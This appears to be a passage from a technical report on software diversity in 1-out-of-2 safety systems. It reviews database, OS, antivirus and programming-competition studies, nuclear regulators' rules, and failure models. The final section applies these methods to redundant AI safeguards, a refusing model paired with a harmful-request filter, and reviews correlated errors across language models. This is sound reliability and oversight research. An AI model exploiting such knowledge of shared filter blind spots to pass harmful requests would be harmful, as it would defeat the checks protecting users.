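Database servers are a convenient case because many competing products accept requests in the same language, SQL. Gashi, Popov and Strigini (2004), in *Fault Diversity among Off-The-Shelf SQL Database Servers*, collected 181 bug reports: 55 for Interbase, 57 for PostgreSQL, 51 for Microsoft SQL Server and 18 for Oracle. Each report came with a script, a series of commands that should trigger the bug. They ran each script on the product named in the report and, where possible, translated it into the other products' dialects of SQL and ran it on those too.

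In *Fault Tolerance via Diversity for Off-The-Shelf Products*, Gashi, Popov and Strigini (2007) updated the counts. Of the 181 bugs, 152 made their own product fail. Twelve of those also made a second product fail, and none affected three or four. However, 70 of the scripts used features that only one product had, so they could not have revealed any overlap.

In four of the 12 coincident failures, both products gave the same wrong result without any warning. In the other eight, a user of the pair would have noticed a problem, because at least one product reported an error or crashed, or because the two results differed. Noticing a problem is not always enough, since a user who sees two different results cannot tell from them alone which is right.

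A second study used 92 bug reports for two later open-source releases, PostgreSQL 7.2 and Firebird 1.0, which descends from Interbase 6.0. It found five coincident failures, and again no bug affected more than two products. The table combines both studies and shows that two releases of one product share far more bugs than two different products do.

| Pair | Bugs that made at least one fail | Bugs that made both fail |
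|---|---|---|
| Interbase 6.0 and Firebird 1.0 | 84 | 57 |
| PostgreSQL 7.0 and PostgreSQL 7.2 | 93 | 35 |
| Firebird 1.0 and PostgreSQL 7.2 | 65 | 2 |
| Interbase 6.0 and PostgreSQL 7.0 | 77 | 1 |

Operating systems show a similar pattern. Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, examined 2,270 security vulnerabilities that the US National Vulnerability Database had listed for 11 server operating systems between 1994 and 2011. With all the bundled software installed, 11 of the 55 pairs of systems shared no vulnerabilities. When the servers had no bundled applications and attackers could reach them only through the network, 21 pairs shared none. Systems from the same family, such as two versions of Windows, shared the most.

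This evidence is weaker than the database evidence because Garcia and colleagues relied on the published list of affected products and did not try each attack on every system. A vulnerability counted as unshared if nobody had noticed it in a second system. A pair may also have no shared vulnerabilities simply because one system has few on record. The study had 444 usable reports for Red Hat but only 31 for OpenSolaris, after removing 52 OpenSolaris reports that did not specify the fault.

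### Why a share of bugs is not a failure probability

Bishop, Gashi and colleagues (2007), in *Reliability Modeling of a 1-Out-Of-2 System*, used the database counts to estimate how much a second product would help. Let β be the share of product A's reported bugs that also make product B fail. Then their estimate is

pfd of the pair = β × pfd of A

The same calculation can start from B's bugs and B's pfd, and if the two results differ, the assessor should use the higher. Two of the 35 Interbase bugs that could run on Microsoft's server made it fail, so β is about 0.06 and, with 90% confidence, below 0.145. Bishop and colleagues concluded that a β of 0.1 or lower was possible for most pairs of products, which would mean at least a tenfold reduction in failures.

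That would not be enough for the invented pair, because a β of 0.1 would give it a pfd of 10⁻⁵, ten times the target. Meeting the target requires a β of 0.01, and showing this with 90% confidence would take about 230 bugs in channel A, none of them shared with channel B.

The estimate also assumes that shared bugs cause failures as often, on average, as unshared ones. A hypothetical example shows how much the estimate depends on this assumption. Suppose channel A has 50 known bugs and channel B shares only one of them. Channel A fails on 100 demands in a million, no demand triggers two bugs, and B fails only on demands that trigger the shared bug.

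| | Number of bugs | Failures of A per million demands, if the shared bug is common | Failures of A per million demands, if the shared bug is rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unshared bugs | 49 | 49 | 99.9 |
| Shared bug | 1 | 51 | 0.1 |
| All bugs | 50 | 100 | 100 |

The bug list, which is the same in both cases, gives a β of 0.02 and an estimated pfd for the pair of 2 × 10⁻⁶. If the shared bug is common, the pair's actual pfd is 5.1 × 10⁻⁵, about 25 times the estimate, because that bug causes more failures than the other 49 together. If the shared bug is rare, the pair's pfd is 10⁻⁷, a twentieth of the estimate.

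The bugs that the database products shared probably differed this much in how often they would cause failures. PostgreSQL 7.2 and Firebird both rejected some valid updates, because they checked for duplicate values after changing each row instead of after changing them all. Gashi and colleagues expected this to happen fairly often in applications that make many updates. Firebird and Microsoft's server both crashed on long arithmetic expressions, but the shortest that crashed both had about 8,000 characters, and few users would ever write one that long.

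Bug reports rarely show these frequencies. Many vendors discourage users from reporting a known bug again, so a bug that causes thousands of failures may appear only once. Users are also more likely to report a crash than a wrong value, which they may not notice for months. Each organisation uses a product differently, so a bug that rarely affects most organisations may affect another every day. In their first study, Gashi and colleagues mention running a few million queries without seeing a failure, although every product had known bugs.

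The count of shared bugs can depend heavily on a single fault. In the first database study, five of the 12 coincident failures occurred because PostgreSQL 7.0.0 could not run a command near the start of five Microsoft bug scripts. Release 7.0.3 corrected this. Bishop and colleagues count six of 18 Microsoft bugs as shared with PostgreSQL, which gives a β of 0.33. With the correction, only one of the 18 would have been shared, and β would have been 0.06.

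Bishop and colleagues argue that their assumption is probably conservative. In some earlier experiments, β was highest for faults that caused frequent failures, and it fell to a steady level when the researchers excluded those faults. Users tend to find such faults first, so a β based on reported bugs may be too high for the bugs that remain. Bishop and colleagues also compared the earlier and later halves of each product's reports to see whether β had changed over time. The largest difference was in Microsoft's bugs. PostgreSQL shared one of the first nine and five of the last nine. The samples were too small to show whether β had changed.

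### Running products on the same demands

If testers run two products on the same realistic demands, common bugs count for more than rare ones. *Diversity for Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) uses data of this kind for antivirus engines. A network of decoy computers collected 1,599 malicious programs over 178 days in 2008. An online service then scanned each program with 32 engines every day for up to 30 days.

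Bishop and colleagues treated each program on each day as a separate demand, which gave up to 47,970 demands per engine. They left out the six worst engines, which had missed more than 10% of demands, because including them would have exaggerated the benefit of diversity. They then worked out what every possible set drawn from the other 26 engines would have missed if an alarm from any one engine in the set counted as a detection.

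| Engines in the set | Possible sets | Sets that missed nothing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 325 | 80 | 25% |
| 3 | 2,600 | 1,353 | 52% |
| 5 | 65,780 | 57,033 | 87% |
| 10 | 5,311,735 | 5,306,587 | 99.9% |
| 15 | 7,726,160 | 7,726,160 | 100% |

The best single engine missed about one demand in 3,700. Adding a second engine did not guarantee a good result. Of the 325 pairs, 131 still missed at least one demand in 1,000.

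For a pair that missed none of the 47,970 demands, it is safer to base the pfd bound on the 1,599 programs, because an engine that recognises a program one day will usually recognise it the next. This gives a pfd below 2.9 × 10⁻³ with 99% confidence. Treating all the demands as independent would give a bound of 9.6 × 10⁻⁵, about a thirtieth of that. Even the higher bound may be too low, because some of the programs were probably variants of one another.

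Choosing a pair because of its perfect record weakens the evidence further. A pair that misses one program in 1,599 on average has a 37% chance of missing none in a sample of that size. Some of the 80 perfect pairs may therefore have perfect records only by chance, so an assessor should test the chosen pair on new samples.

Bishop and colleagues also found that the share of imperfect sets fell faster and faster as they added engines. They hoped that a formula fitted to this curve might predict the performance of large sets from tests of small ones. However, the size of the pool may explain much of the curve. If 14 of the 26 engines miss a certain program, a randomly chosen set of eight misses it only if all eight belong to those 14. The probability of this is 0.19%, and for a set of ten it is 0.019%. The observed share of imperfect sets also fell tenfold between eight and ten engines. The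 curve may therefore be of little use for predicting the performance of sets chosen from a larger pool.

The decoys collected only malicious programs, so the data could not show how often the engines would raise false alarms. Adding an engine to such a set can only increase the number of false alarms.

### Large collections of programs

Programming competition websites offer far more versions of a program than any vendor does. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) presents a study of 36,123 programs written to one specification. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008) describes the wider collection of more than 2.5 million programs for over 1,500 problems. For most of the problems studied, van der Meulen ran each program on 2,500 or 10,000 demands and recorded which ones it failed on, so the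 failures of any two programs for the same problem could be compared.

When the programs were unreliable, their failures were close to independent. When they were reliable, a pair's average probability of undetected failure was about a hundred times lower than a single program's. This is a large gain, but much smaller than independence would give. If two programs each fail on one demand in 10,000 and their failures are independent, the pair will fail 10,000 times less often than either. Using different languages helped a little more, but not much when the languages were chosen from C, C++ and Pascal.

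A hundredfold improvement on channel A would give the invented pair a pfd of exactly 10⁻⁶. An assessor cannot claim this from the competition results, because the hundredfold gain is an average over many pairs and problems. The programs were also small, and their authors could try again whenever the website rejected an attempt.

The website's verdicts are not fully reliable either. *Who Judges the Judge* (2023) examined 939 programming problems and found that the judging platform had accepted at least one faulty program for 43.4% of them. Van der Meulen ran separate tests but still had to choose one program for each problem as the correct reference. An error in that program would have affected the results for all the others.

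Language models can now produce large collections of programs cheaply, but the failures of these programs may overlap more than those of programs written by people. In Ron and colleagues' experiment with AI coding agents, among the pairs in which both programs failed, more than half failed on identical inputs. The experiment used a single task, so it does not show that overlap is generally greater for programs written by language models.

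Designers can now generate dozens of versions cheaply, test them all on the same demands and keep the two whose failures overlap least. Dozens of versions form hundreds of pairs, so some would look good by luck. As with the antivirus engines, the chosen pair would need fresh tests. Selection also cannot remove a mistake in the specification, because all the versions follow the same specification.

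### Popov's method for upgraded systems

Evidence about products comes mostly from other people's use, but a safety case needs a claim for one particular plant. Popov considers an old safety system that contains a part no longer on sale. Engineers keep the rest of the system and replace this part with two different off-the-shelf products in a 1-out-of-2 arrangement, such as two sensors that work on different physical principles. The assessor has a long record for the old equipment in this plant and some evidence about the new products from elsewhere, but no record of the two working together.

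A full model of this arrangement has 15 unknown probabilities. If the interface between the new pair and the rest of the system is simple enough to test exhaustively, the assessor may be able to assume that it is perfect, which leaves seven. Popov avoids specifying all seven together by using two simpler models, or "views", with three unknowns each.

- The coarse view treats the new pair as a single component. Its unknowns are the pfd of the rest of the system, the pfd of the pair, and the probability that both fail on the same demand.
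- The refined view covers only the pair. Its unknowns are the pfd of each channel and the pfd of the pair, as in clear-box inference.

The assessor states a prior for each view. The old equipment's record supports the prior for the coarse view, and the evidence about the products supports the prior for the refined view. The upgraded system is then tested or operated for a period, while someone records which components fail on each demand. The assessor updates both views on this new record and obtains two different posteriors for the pair's pfd. Finally, the assessor corrects the coarse view using the more detailed result from the refined view, which Popov calls recalibration.

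In the earlier clear-box example, channel A failed three times and channel B ten times, but they never failed together. Considering only the pair's successes gives a mean pfd of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, while using each channel's record gives 6.5 × 10⁻⁶. Suppose the rest of the system has a mean pfd of 10⁻⁵, and the whole system fails if either the rest or the pair fails. Using each channel's record then lowers the bound on the system's mean pfd from 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁵.

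In Popov's simulated examples, recalibrated predictions were often more accurate than those of the less detailed models, but not always.

The bug studies can contribute to the prior for the refined view. Suppose the assessor starts with a uniform prior for the chance that B fails when A fails, and treats each of A's known bugs as one observed failure of A. The table shows how many more times A would have to fail without B also failing to bring the invented pair's mean pfd down to 10⁻⁶. It uses two bug records, one for Interbase with Oracle and one for Interbase with PostgreSQL.

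| Evidence from bug reports | Mean chance that B fails when A fails | Failures of A that B must handle | Demands this would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 98 | 980,000 |
| 31 bugs, none shared | 3.0% | 67 | 670,000 |
| 28 bugs, one shared | 6.7% | 170 | 1,700,000 |

A clean bug record would reduce the testing by about a third. A single shared bug would increase it by about 70%, even though the mean before testing would still fall from 50% to 6.7%. This is because the target allows B to fail on only 1% of A's failures, and one shared bug in 28 suggests a higher figure. Treating a bug report as equal to an observed failure is generous, since nobody knows how often each bug occurs in the new plant. A cautious assessor would give the reports less weight and so save less testing.

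The shared interface needs separate evidence, because a fault there can disable both channels. A pair of database servers has the same weakness, since it needs extra software to pass each request to both products and compare their answers. Gashi and colleagues left failures of this software out of their estimate of the benefit of diversity. An interface pfd of 10⁻⁵ would make the invented pair miss its target even if its channels never failed together.

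## Deciding how much credit to allow for diversity

Safety assessments often apply a general rule to a pair of channels instead of calculating a bound for that pair. Some rules set a claim limit, the lowest pfd that anyone may claim whatever the evidence. Others use a common-cause factor, which assumes that a fixed share of one channel's failures also affects the other. A regulator may require a diverse backup without giving it any numerical value. For the invented pair, a typical limit and a typical factor both give a pfd of 10⁻⁵, ten times the target.

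### Claim limits

ONR, the British nuclear regulator, considers 10⁻⁴ the lowest pfd that anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system, at 95% to 99% confidence. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), ONR's guide for inspectors, sets out this limit and is due for review in December 2026. Without a sufficiently robust justification, ONR would limit the claim to about 0.3. ONR could accept claims below 10⁻⁴ if software engineering improves.

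Regulators and technical organisations from nine countries take a similar view. In the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), they agree to treat any claim below 10⁻⁴ for one software-based system with "extreme caution".

A second British limit covers common-cause failure. According to ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), claims should generally be no better than one failure in 100,000 demands (10⁻⁵). The limit may have to be 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻³ if the system is complex or novel. An assessor who treats the invented pair as one system with two diverse parts can therefore claim 10⁻⁵ at best. If the software is complex enough to raise the limit to 10⁻⁴, channel B adds nothing to the claim.

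An operator who needs a lower figure has to provide at least two independent safety measures, as at Sizewell B. ONR gives the combined requirement for that plant's two protection systems as 10⁻⁷, the product of their separate requirements. Sizewell B's operator therefore received full credit for independence, which the invented pair cannot assume even though it has the same two pfds. The justification relied on Sizewell B's secondary system being simple hardware.

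For two complex computer-based systems, ONR says that whether the claims can be multiplied "remains an open question despite significant research". One of the two papers it cites is Littlewood and Povyakalo's on doubt about independence. If a protection function needs a pfd below 10⁻⁴ and its failure could cause a large radioactive release, ONR expects a simple hardware-based secondary system. It may accept two software-based systems as a "special case", but the operator then has to examine the technical issues and precedents, follow the relevant research, and commission an independent assessment of everything that could make both systems fail. ONR does not say what pfd could be claimed in such a case.

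Making channel B hard-wired would therefore bring the invented pair closer to what ONR expects, but the product of the two pfds would still not be a safe bound, because both channels could be weak on the same kinds of demand. The six-class example from Bishop and colleagues had one hardware-only channel, and its worst case was nearly 14 times the product of the channels' overall pfds.

The task force also declines to set a number for a software pair, and asks for a target that is "demonstrably conservative". It does rule out building a strong claim from weak systems. Four systems with a pfd of 0.1 each would together have a pfd of 10⁻⁴ if they failed independently, but the task force does not accept them in place of one system that achieves 10⁻⁴. ONR is equally strict about systems that are not safety systems, such as plant controls. If several of them help prevent the same accident, their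 combined claim should be no better than about 0.1.

### Common-cause factors

A common-cause factor is usually written β, as is the share of common bugs that Bishop and colleagues estimated for database products. In hardware reliability work, analysts more often choose β from a checklist. IEC 61508 includes an optional checklist method in which the analyst scores the separation of the channels, their diversity and staff training, among other things. The total score determines β, which ranges from 0.5% to 10% for a pair of channels.

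For two different channels, with β applied to the better one, the calculation is

pfd of the pair = β × pfdA + (1 − β) × pfdA × (pfdB − β × pfdA)

The first term covers the shared failures, and the second treats all other failures as independent. With β = 0.1, the first term for the invented pair is 10⁻⁵ and the second is about 9 × 10⁻⁸. The second term is usually small enough to leave out.

The result depends on which channel's pfd is multiplied by β. Applying a β of 0.1 to channel B would give 10⁻⁴, which is the pfd of channel A alone, so there would be no credit for the second channel.

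The table shows how each rule responds when one channel improves.

| Rule | Invented pair | If channel A's pfd were 10⁻⁵ | If channel B's pfd were 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the channels' pfds | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
| β of 0.1 on the better channel | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Common-cause limit of 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| No credit for diversity | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |

The β-factor and the limit on the pair give the same claim for the hypothetical pair only because channel A's pfd is 10⁻⁴. If A's pfd were ten times lower, the pair would meet its target with a β of 0.1, but under the limit the claim would not change. Claiming that lower pfd for A would also breach the 10⁻⁴ limit for a single computer-based system.

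A β of 0.1 may be too low for software, even though it is the highest value on the IEC 61508 scale. That scale is for hardware failures, and two programs could fail together far more often. The true β for the invented pair is the chance that B fails when A fails, which could be anything up to 1. To show with 99% confidence that it is no higher than 0.1, testers would have to see B succeed on 44 consecutive failures of A, which would take about 440,000 demands.

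### Requiring diversity without a number

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has no equivalent figure for a diverse pair. Its 1993 policy required applicants to assume that a common-cause failure occurred in the digital system during each accident in the plant's safety analysis. If this failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a diverse means of performing either that function or a different one that would also protect the plant. The applicant also had to show that the same failure was unlikely to disable the diverse means.

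In August 2022 the NRC's staff proposed, in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation* (Dorman, 2022), that applicants could use risk analysis to show that a plant did not need a diverse automatic backup. The staff would still not accept a calculation that lowered the probability of a common-cause failure to reflect good design, at least for the systems most important to safety. They thought there was too little experience to estimate the probability of such failures, so applicants would have to use a deliberately high bounding value.

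Suppose the invented pair protects against a plant fault that occurs once in 1,000 years. If the applicant gives channel B no credit, the pair fails to stop the fault about once in ten million years. The applicant might argue, without knowing how the channels' failures overlap, that this is too rare to matter. If the plant fault occurred every year, the same bounding value would give one unprotected fault in 10,000 years, which would be too frequent for that argument to hold.

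The Commission approved the proposal with edits in May 2023, and Veil (2023) issued the new text to the staff that July in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation and Control*. A plant must still have a diverse means if a common-cause failure is significant to risk and the applicant cannot show that other measures are adequate.

NRC reviewers apply the policy using the agency's *BTP 7-19* (2024). If a digital system contains enough diversity, the reviewer can eliminate a common-cause failure "from further consideration". Each diverse part must be able to perform the safety function alone. The parts must not depend on shared resources, such as a power supply, memory or communication link, whose failure could defeat the function. They also must not share engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect both.

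The invented pair could therefore receive either full credit or none. If it meets the criteria, the reviewer accepts that coincident failure need not be analysed. Otherwise the applicant must address the failure in another way or show that its consequences or risk are acceptable. Neither outcome gives an assessor a pfd to compare with 10⁻⁶.

Full credit is hard to reconcile with the research on software diversity, because programs with no defect or component in common can still fail together on hard demands. This weakens the NRC's argument that diverse parts will have different hidden defects, so a failure in one will not result in a failure in the others. The NRC also has a method for scoring a system's diversity, but it tells reviewers not to accept the score as the only justification because nobody has benchmarked the method.

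### A model of how faults arise

Littlewood and colleagues describe limits on the credit for redundancy as "rules of thumb" that an industry accepts by consensus. These rules may lack a solid scientific basis, and there is comparatively little experience with software to support the consensus. ONR presents its figure of 10⁻⁵ as a judgement about what existing data and methods could support for a simple system.

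Popov and Strigini (2001), in *The Reliability of Diverse Systems*, look for a firmer basis in how faults get into programs. They consider two teams that follow the same development process without communicating. They treat this as the worst case because they expect pairs of programs to do better if managers also force the designs to differ.

Their model has a fixed list of possible faults. Fault i has a probability p(i) of being in a finished program, after all the inspection and testing, and a probability q(i) of affecting a random demand. No demand is affected by more than one fault, and the presence of one fault does not change the chance of another. Because the teams work independently, both programs contain fault i with probability p(i)². Therefore

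mean pfd of one program = Σ p(i) q(i)

mean pfd of a pair = Σ p(i)² q(i) ≤ pmax × mean pfd of one program

where pmax is the probability of the most likely fault. If no fault has more than a 10% chance of surviving in a program, a pair is on average at least ten times as reliable as one program. Bishop and Strigini's later bound uses the hardest demand in a similar way. An assessor may find pmax easier to estimate, because a developer can record which mistakes its teams make and how many reach the finished product.

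The average pfd can be low even when many pairs are bad, so Popov and Strigini also derive a result for confidence bounds. They assume many possible faults with small effects, so the pfds are roughly normally distributed. Any confidence bound for a pair is then at most √(pmax(1 + pmax)) times the same bound for one program. The table applies both results to a process whose single programs have a pfd of 10⁻⁴, first as a mean and then as a 99% bound.

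| Probability of the most likely fault | Highest mean pfd for a pair | Highest 99% bound for a pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.0001 | 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

In this model, a regulator who allows a β of 0.1 on a high-confidence figure is therefore assuming a pmax of about 1%. Reaching 10⁻⁶ with the same confidence would require that no fault have more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving, and few developers could produce evidence for that. The true gain may be much larger than these guaranteed values, but calculating it would require knowing every p(i) and q(i).

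Popov and Strigini then ask whether diversity becomes more or less valuable as development improves. For programs with few faults, they measure the gain by comparing the chance that one program has any fault with the chance that two programs share a fault. The gain always rises if an improvement reduces the probability of every fault by the same proportion, but it can fall if the improvement reduces only some of these probabilities. The table shows this for a process with two possible faults.

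| Process | Chance that one program has a fault | Chance that two programs share a fault | Gain from diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults with probabilities of 10% and 1% | 10.9% | 1.01% | 10.8 |
| The 1% fault eliminated | 10.0% | 1.00% | 10.0 |
| The 10% fault halved | 6.0% | 0.26% | 22.9 |
| Both faults halved | 5.5% | 0.25% | 21.7 |

Eliminating the rarer fault slightly reduces the gain, because diversity already protected the pair against a mistake that two teams would seldom both make. Popov and Strigini state that the gain is certain to rise when the improvement affects the less likely faults, but their own formula contradicts this, as the second row shows. They are still right that the gain from diversity is not constant, so a value of β measured under one development process may be wrong for another.

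A lower gain is a reason to reconsider the cost of the second program, but not a reason to avoid improving the process, because the pair becomes more reliable in every row.

Popov and Strigini discuss how much each simplifying assumption matters. One misunderstanding can cause several faults, which violates the assumption that faults arise independently within a program. This affects the confidence bounds but not the result for the mean. Different mistakes can also make a program fail on the same demands, so an assessor who counts each mistake separately may set pmax too low. The records may also be misleading, because developers know most about the faults that are easy to find.

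The published evidence gives the model only limited support. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, pairing the programs greatly reduced both the mean and the spread of the pfds, as the model predicts. But the programs had too few faults for the normal approximation to fit, so the experiment could not test the formula for confidence bounds.

### For and against a fixed limit

A claim limit allows for shared causes that nobody has identified, as does Littlewood and Rushby's term C. An assessor can check a pair for common power supplies and compilers, but not for a misunderstanding that everyone involved shares. A limit also gives some protection against mistakes in the argument for independence. For the invented pair before any testing, the common-cause limit is about as strict as assuming a 10% chance that the channels fail together more often than independent channels would.

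Limits are also simple. A regulator can apply one consistently to many plants without judging a joint prior for each pair of channels, and an operator cannot get round it by making optimistic assumptions.

The weakness of a limit is that it allows the same claim for very different pairs. If channel B has all of A's faults as well as its own, the invented pair's pfd is 10⁻⁴, and a claim of 10⁻⁵ is ten times too low. At the other extreme, a pair might pass 4.6 million realistic tests without a coincident failure, enough to support 10⁻⁶ with 99% confidence, and the limit would still allow a claim of only 10⁻⁵. Under a strict limit, the operator also can't claim a lower pfd by making the channels more different or testing them together.

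A conservative limit for software can also distort a plant's risk analysis, because analysts normally use best estimates for equipment failures. If hardware contributes 10⁻⁶ to a system's pfd and the analyst enters 10⁻⁵ for shared software faults, software accounts for 91% of the total, even if it is not the main danger. Researchers working for ONR found too little guidance on how to produce best-estimate figures for software. ONR's guide does allow risk analysis to use figures with 50% confidence. About 7,000 failure-free tests support a pfd of 10⁻⁴ at that level, compared with 46,000 at 99%.

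These objections apply mostly to a limit that evidence cannot change. ONR would consider a strong case for a better common-cause figure in exceptional circumstances, and long tests of the complete pair would be the most direct evidence for such a figure. An assessor should be equally ready to allow less than the standard credit, because many of the AI-written pairs in Ron and colleagues' experiment deserved none.

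### Questions to ask about a diversity argument

The task force lists fifteen ways to make two systems differ, from separate teams to different operating systems, and acknowledges that this guidance rests mainly on engineering judgement. It says that a claim of very high reliability requires dissimilar means throughout development, and that any exception should reduce the claim, but it does not say by how much. The assessor therefore has to ask what the channels still share and what effect each shared item could have.

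The assessor should first ask who wrote the requirements for each channel and from what documents, because separate programming teams give no protection against mistakes in shared requirements. In Popov and Strigini's model, a fault with a 1% chance of appearing in each program has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in both if the teams make the mistake separately. If the fault comes from a shared specification, the chance is 1%. For a fault that affects one demand in 1,000, the shared specification adds 10⁻⁵ to the pair's mean pfd, compared with 10⁻⁷ for separate mistakes. The assessor should also ask who answered the teams' questions about unclear requirements, since one wrong answer sent to both teams has the same effect as a mistake in a shared specification.

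The task force puts particular weight on functional diversity, where each channel trips the reactor on a different measurement. This diversity helps less if both measurements come from the same model of "smart" sensor, which contains its own software. Nuclear engineers who analysed one such sensor found 16,000 lines of code for sensing and another 100,000 for communication.

Tools and platforms need the same scrutiny. Two application programs may run on one operating system, or be built with one compiler that makes the same error in both. The assessor should also examine the tools that engineers use after the system enters service. A faulty calibration tool, for example, could put wrong trip settings into both channels on the same day.

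The assessor should find out whether the two teams tested with the same data, and where the expected results came from. Suppose each team has a 10% chance of making a certain mistake, and a set of tests has a 90% chance of revealing it. The probability that the fault survives in both programs is 1 in 10,000 with separate sets of tests, but 1 in 1,000 with one shared set, because tests that miss the fault in one program also miss it in the other. If the expected results are wrong, both programs can pass with the same fault.

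Assessors should ask not only whether the programmers talked to each other, but also whether the same specialists reviewed both designs, whether anyone moved from one team to the other, and whether one maintenance group will change both channels. The task force recommends that each channel have its own teams for deriving the requirements, writing the software and checking it.

Finally, the assessor should ask how the answers affected the claimed figure. If the operator would have claimed 10⁻⁶ even with a shared compiler, shared sensors and one set of test data, the claim does not depend on the evidence of diversity.

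## Applying the methods to redundant AI safeguards in ordinary use

Companies that offer AI models to the public also use redundant safeguards. A company may train its model to refuse harmful requests and add a separate filter, a second AI model that blocks requests it classes as harmful. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents one such filter and reports that these filters are becoming a standard part of deployed systems. A harmful request succeeds only if the filter passes it and the model answers it, so the two safeguards form a 1-out-of-2 system. The methods for reactor protection apply most directly to ordinary use, where nobody has designed the requests to defeat the safeguards.

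### What counts as a demand

A demand is a harmful request together with everything else the safeguards receive, such as the earlier conversation. The two channels are the refusing model, which fails if it gives the harmful help, and the filter, which fails if it lets the request pass. The operational profile is the mix of harmful requests that real users send, by topic, language and wording.

Harmless requests make up nearly all traffic, but they are not demands in this sense. Some assessments do count such cases. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, treat every decision by a self-driving car's safety monitor as a demand, whether or not the monitor needed to intervene. Either convention works, but they give very different figures. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a filter that misses 2% of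 harmful requests misses 2 in 100,000 of all requests, and a filter that never blocked anything would miss only 1 in 1,000.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. In the formula for the pair's pfd, a(x) and b(x) then become probabilities between 0 and 1. The formula still holds if the two channels' random choices are independent on each request.

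| Method | Use for two AI safeguards |
|---|---|
| Bounds from the channels' own pfds | Unchanged |
| Separate figures for each class of demand | Works with classes such as topic and language |
| Failure-free tests | Work, but only where misses are rare |
| Updating on each channel's record | Works if testers send every request to both channels |
| Stated doubt about dependence | Works, but the evidence points to a large doubt |
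| Common-cause factor | The formula works, but there is no accepted value of β |
| Possible perfection | Needs a channel simple enough to verify |

Operating records often lack some of the data that the fourth method needs. If the filter comes first, the model never receives the requests that the filter blocks, so nobody learns whether the model would have refused them.

### Counting joint misses

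Suppose a company tests two filters on the same 5,000 harmful requests, chosen with realistic frequencies. Each filter misses 100 of them, or 2%. If the filters failed independently, they would both miss about 100 × 100 / 5,000 = 2 requests, but in the test they both miss 40.

The pair's pfd is therefore about 40 / 5,000, or 0.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.57% to 1.09%. Adding the second filter cut the misses by a factor of 2.5, but would have cut them by a factor of 50 if the two filters failed independently.

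The assessor needs no prior or conservative bound here, because the count already includes any dependence between the filters. A stated belief could even do harm, since an assessor who was 90% confident that the filters were no worse than independent could have claimed a mean pfd of 0.24% before the test, less than a third of the observed rate.

The precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of joint misses. With ten, the 95% interval runs from about half the estimate to nearly twice it. To expect ten, testers need 1,250 harmful requests if the pair's pfd is 0.8%, a million if it is 10⁻⁵, and ten million if it is 10⁻⁶, the target for the invented reactor pair. Few companies could collect and label that many. Conservative methods become useful when the largest test a company can run is too small to produce more than one or two joint misses. For example, 5,000 requests without a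 joint miss would support only the claim that the pfd is no higher than 9.2 × 10⁻⁴, at 99% confidence.

### How often AI models err together

Published studies measure overlap in several ways, and the 40 joint misses look very different under each.

| Measure | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Chance that both filters miss a harmful request | 0.8% |
| Chance that B misses when A misses | 40% |
| Chance that both miss when at least one does | 25% |
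| Joint misses compared with independence | 20 times |
| Agreement beyond chance (κ) | 0.39 |
| Chance of the same wrong answer when both are wrong | 100% |

The third measure appears in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). The fifth, κ, compares how often the filters are right together or wrong together with what chance would produce. It is 0 for independent filters and 1 for filters that always fail together. If both channels have the same pfd, p, the chance that B fails when A fails is

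p + κ(1 − p)

When two channels have the same very low failure rate, the probability that one fails given that the other has failed is close to κ, so κ acts as a common-cause factor. The same κ therefore increases joint failures, relative to independent channels, by a larger factor when the channels are more reliable. With a κ of 0.39, two filters that each miss 1 request in 1,000 would fail together about 390 times as often as independent ones.

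Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the last measure in the table. They compared how 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and how 71 models answered 14,042 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models.

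These percentages cannot serve as a β for two filters, because they describe what happens when both models err, not how often both err. A filter can only pass or block a request, so two filters that are both wrong always give the same wrong answer.

One pair of models in the study shows the risk of relying on suppliers' names as evidence of diversity. A Google model and a model from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions on the second leaderboard, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

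In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a refined version of κ that also accounts for each model's confidence in its answers. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The overlap in mistakes rose with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and an early analysis suggested that using a different architecture might not be enough to avoid it.

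Later studies report substantial overlap in other tasks. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) compares which of 500 calculation problems five models solved, and reports correlations between 0.38 and 0.65 for pairs of models. The overlap in the filter example is at the low end of that range. Nogueira and colleagues inspected faulty programs written by different models and found that even those with different patterns of failure often shared a root cause.

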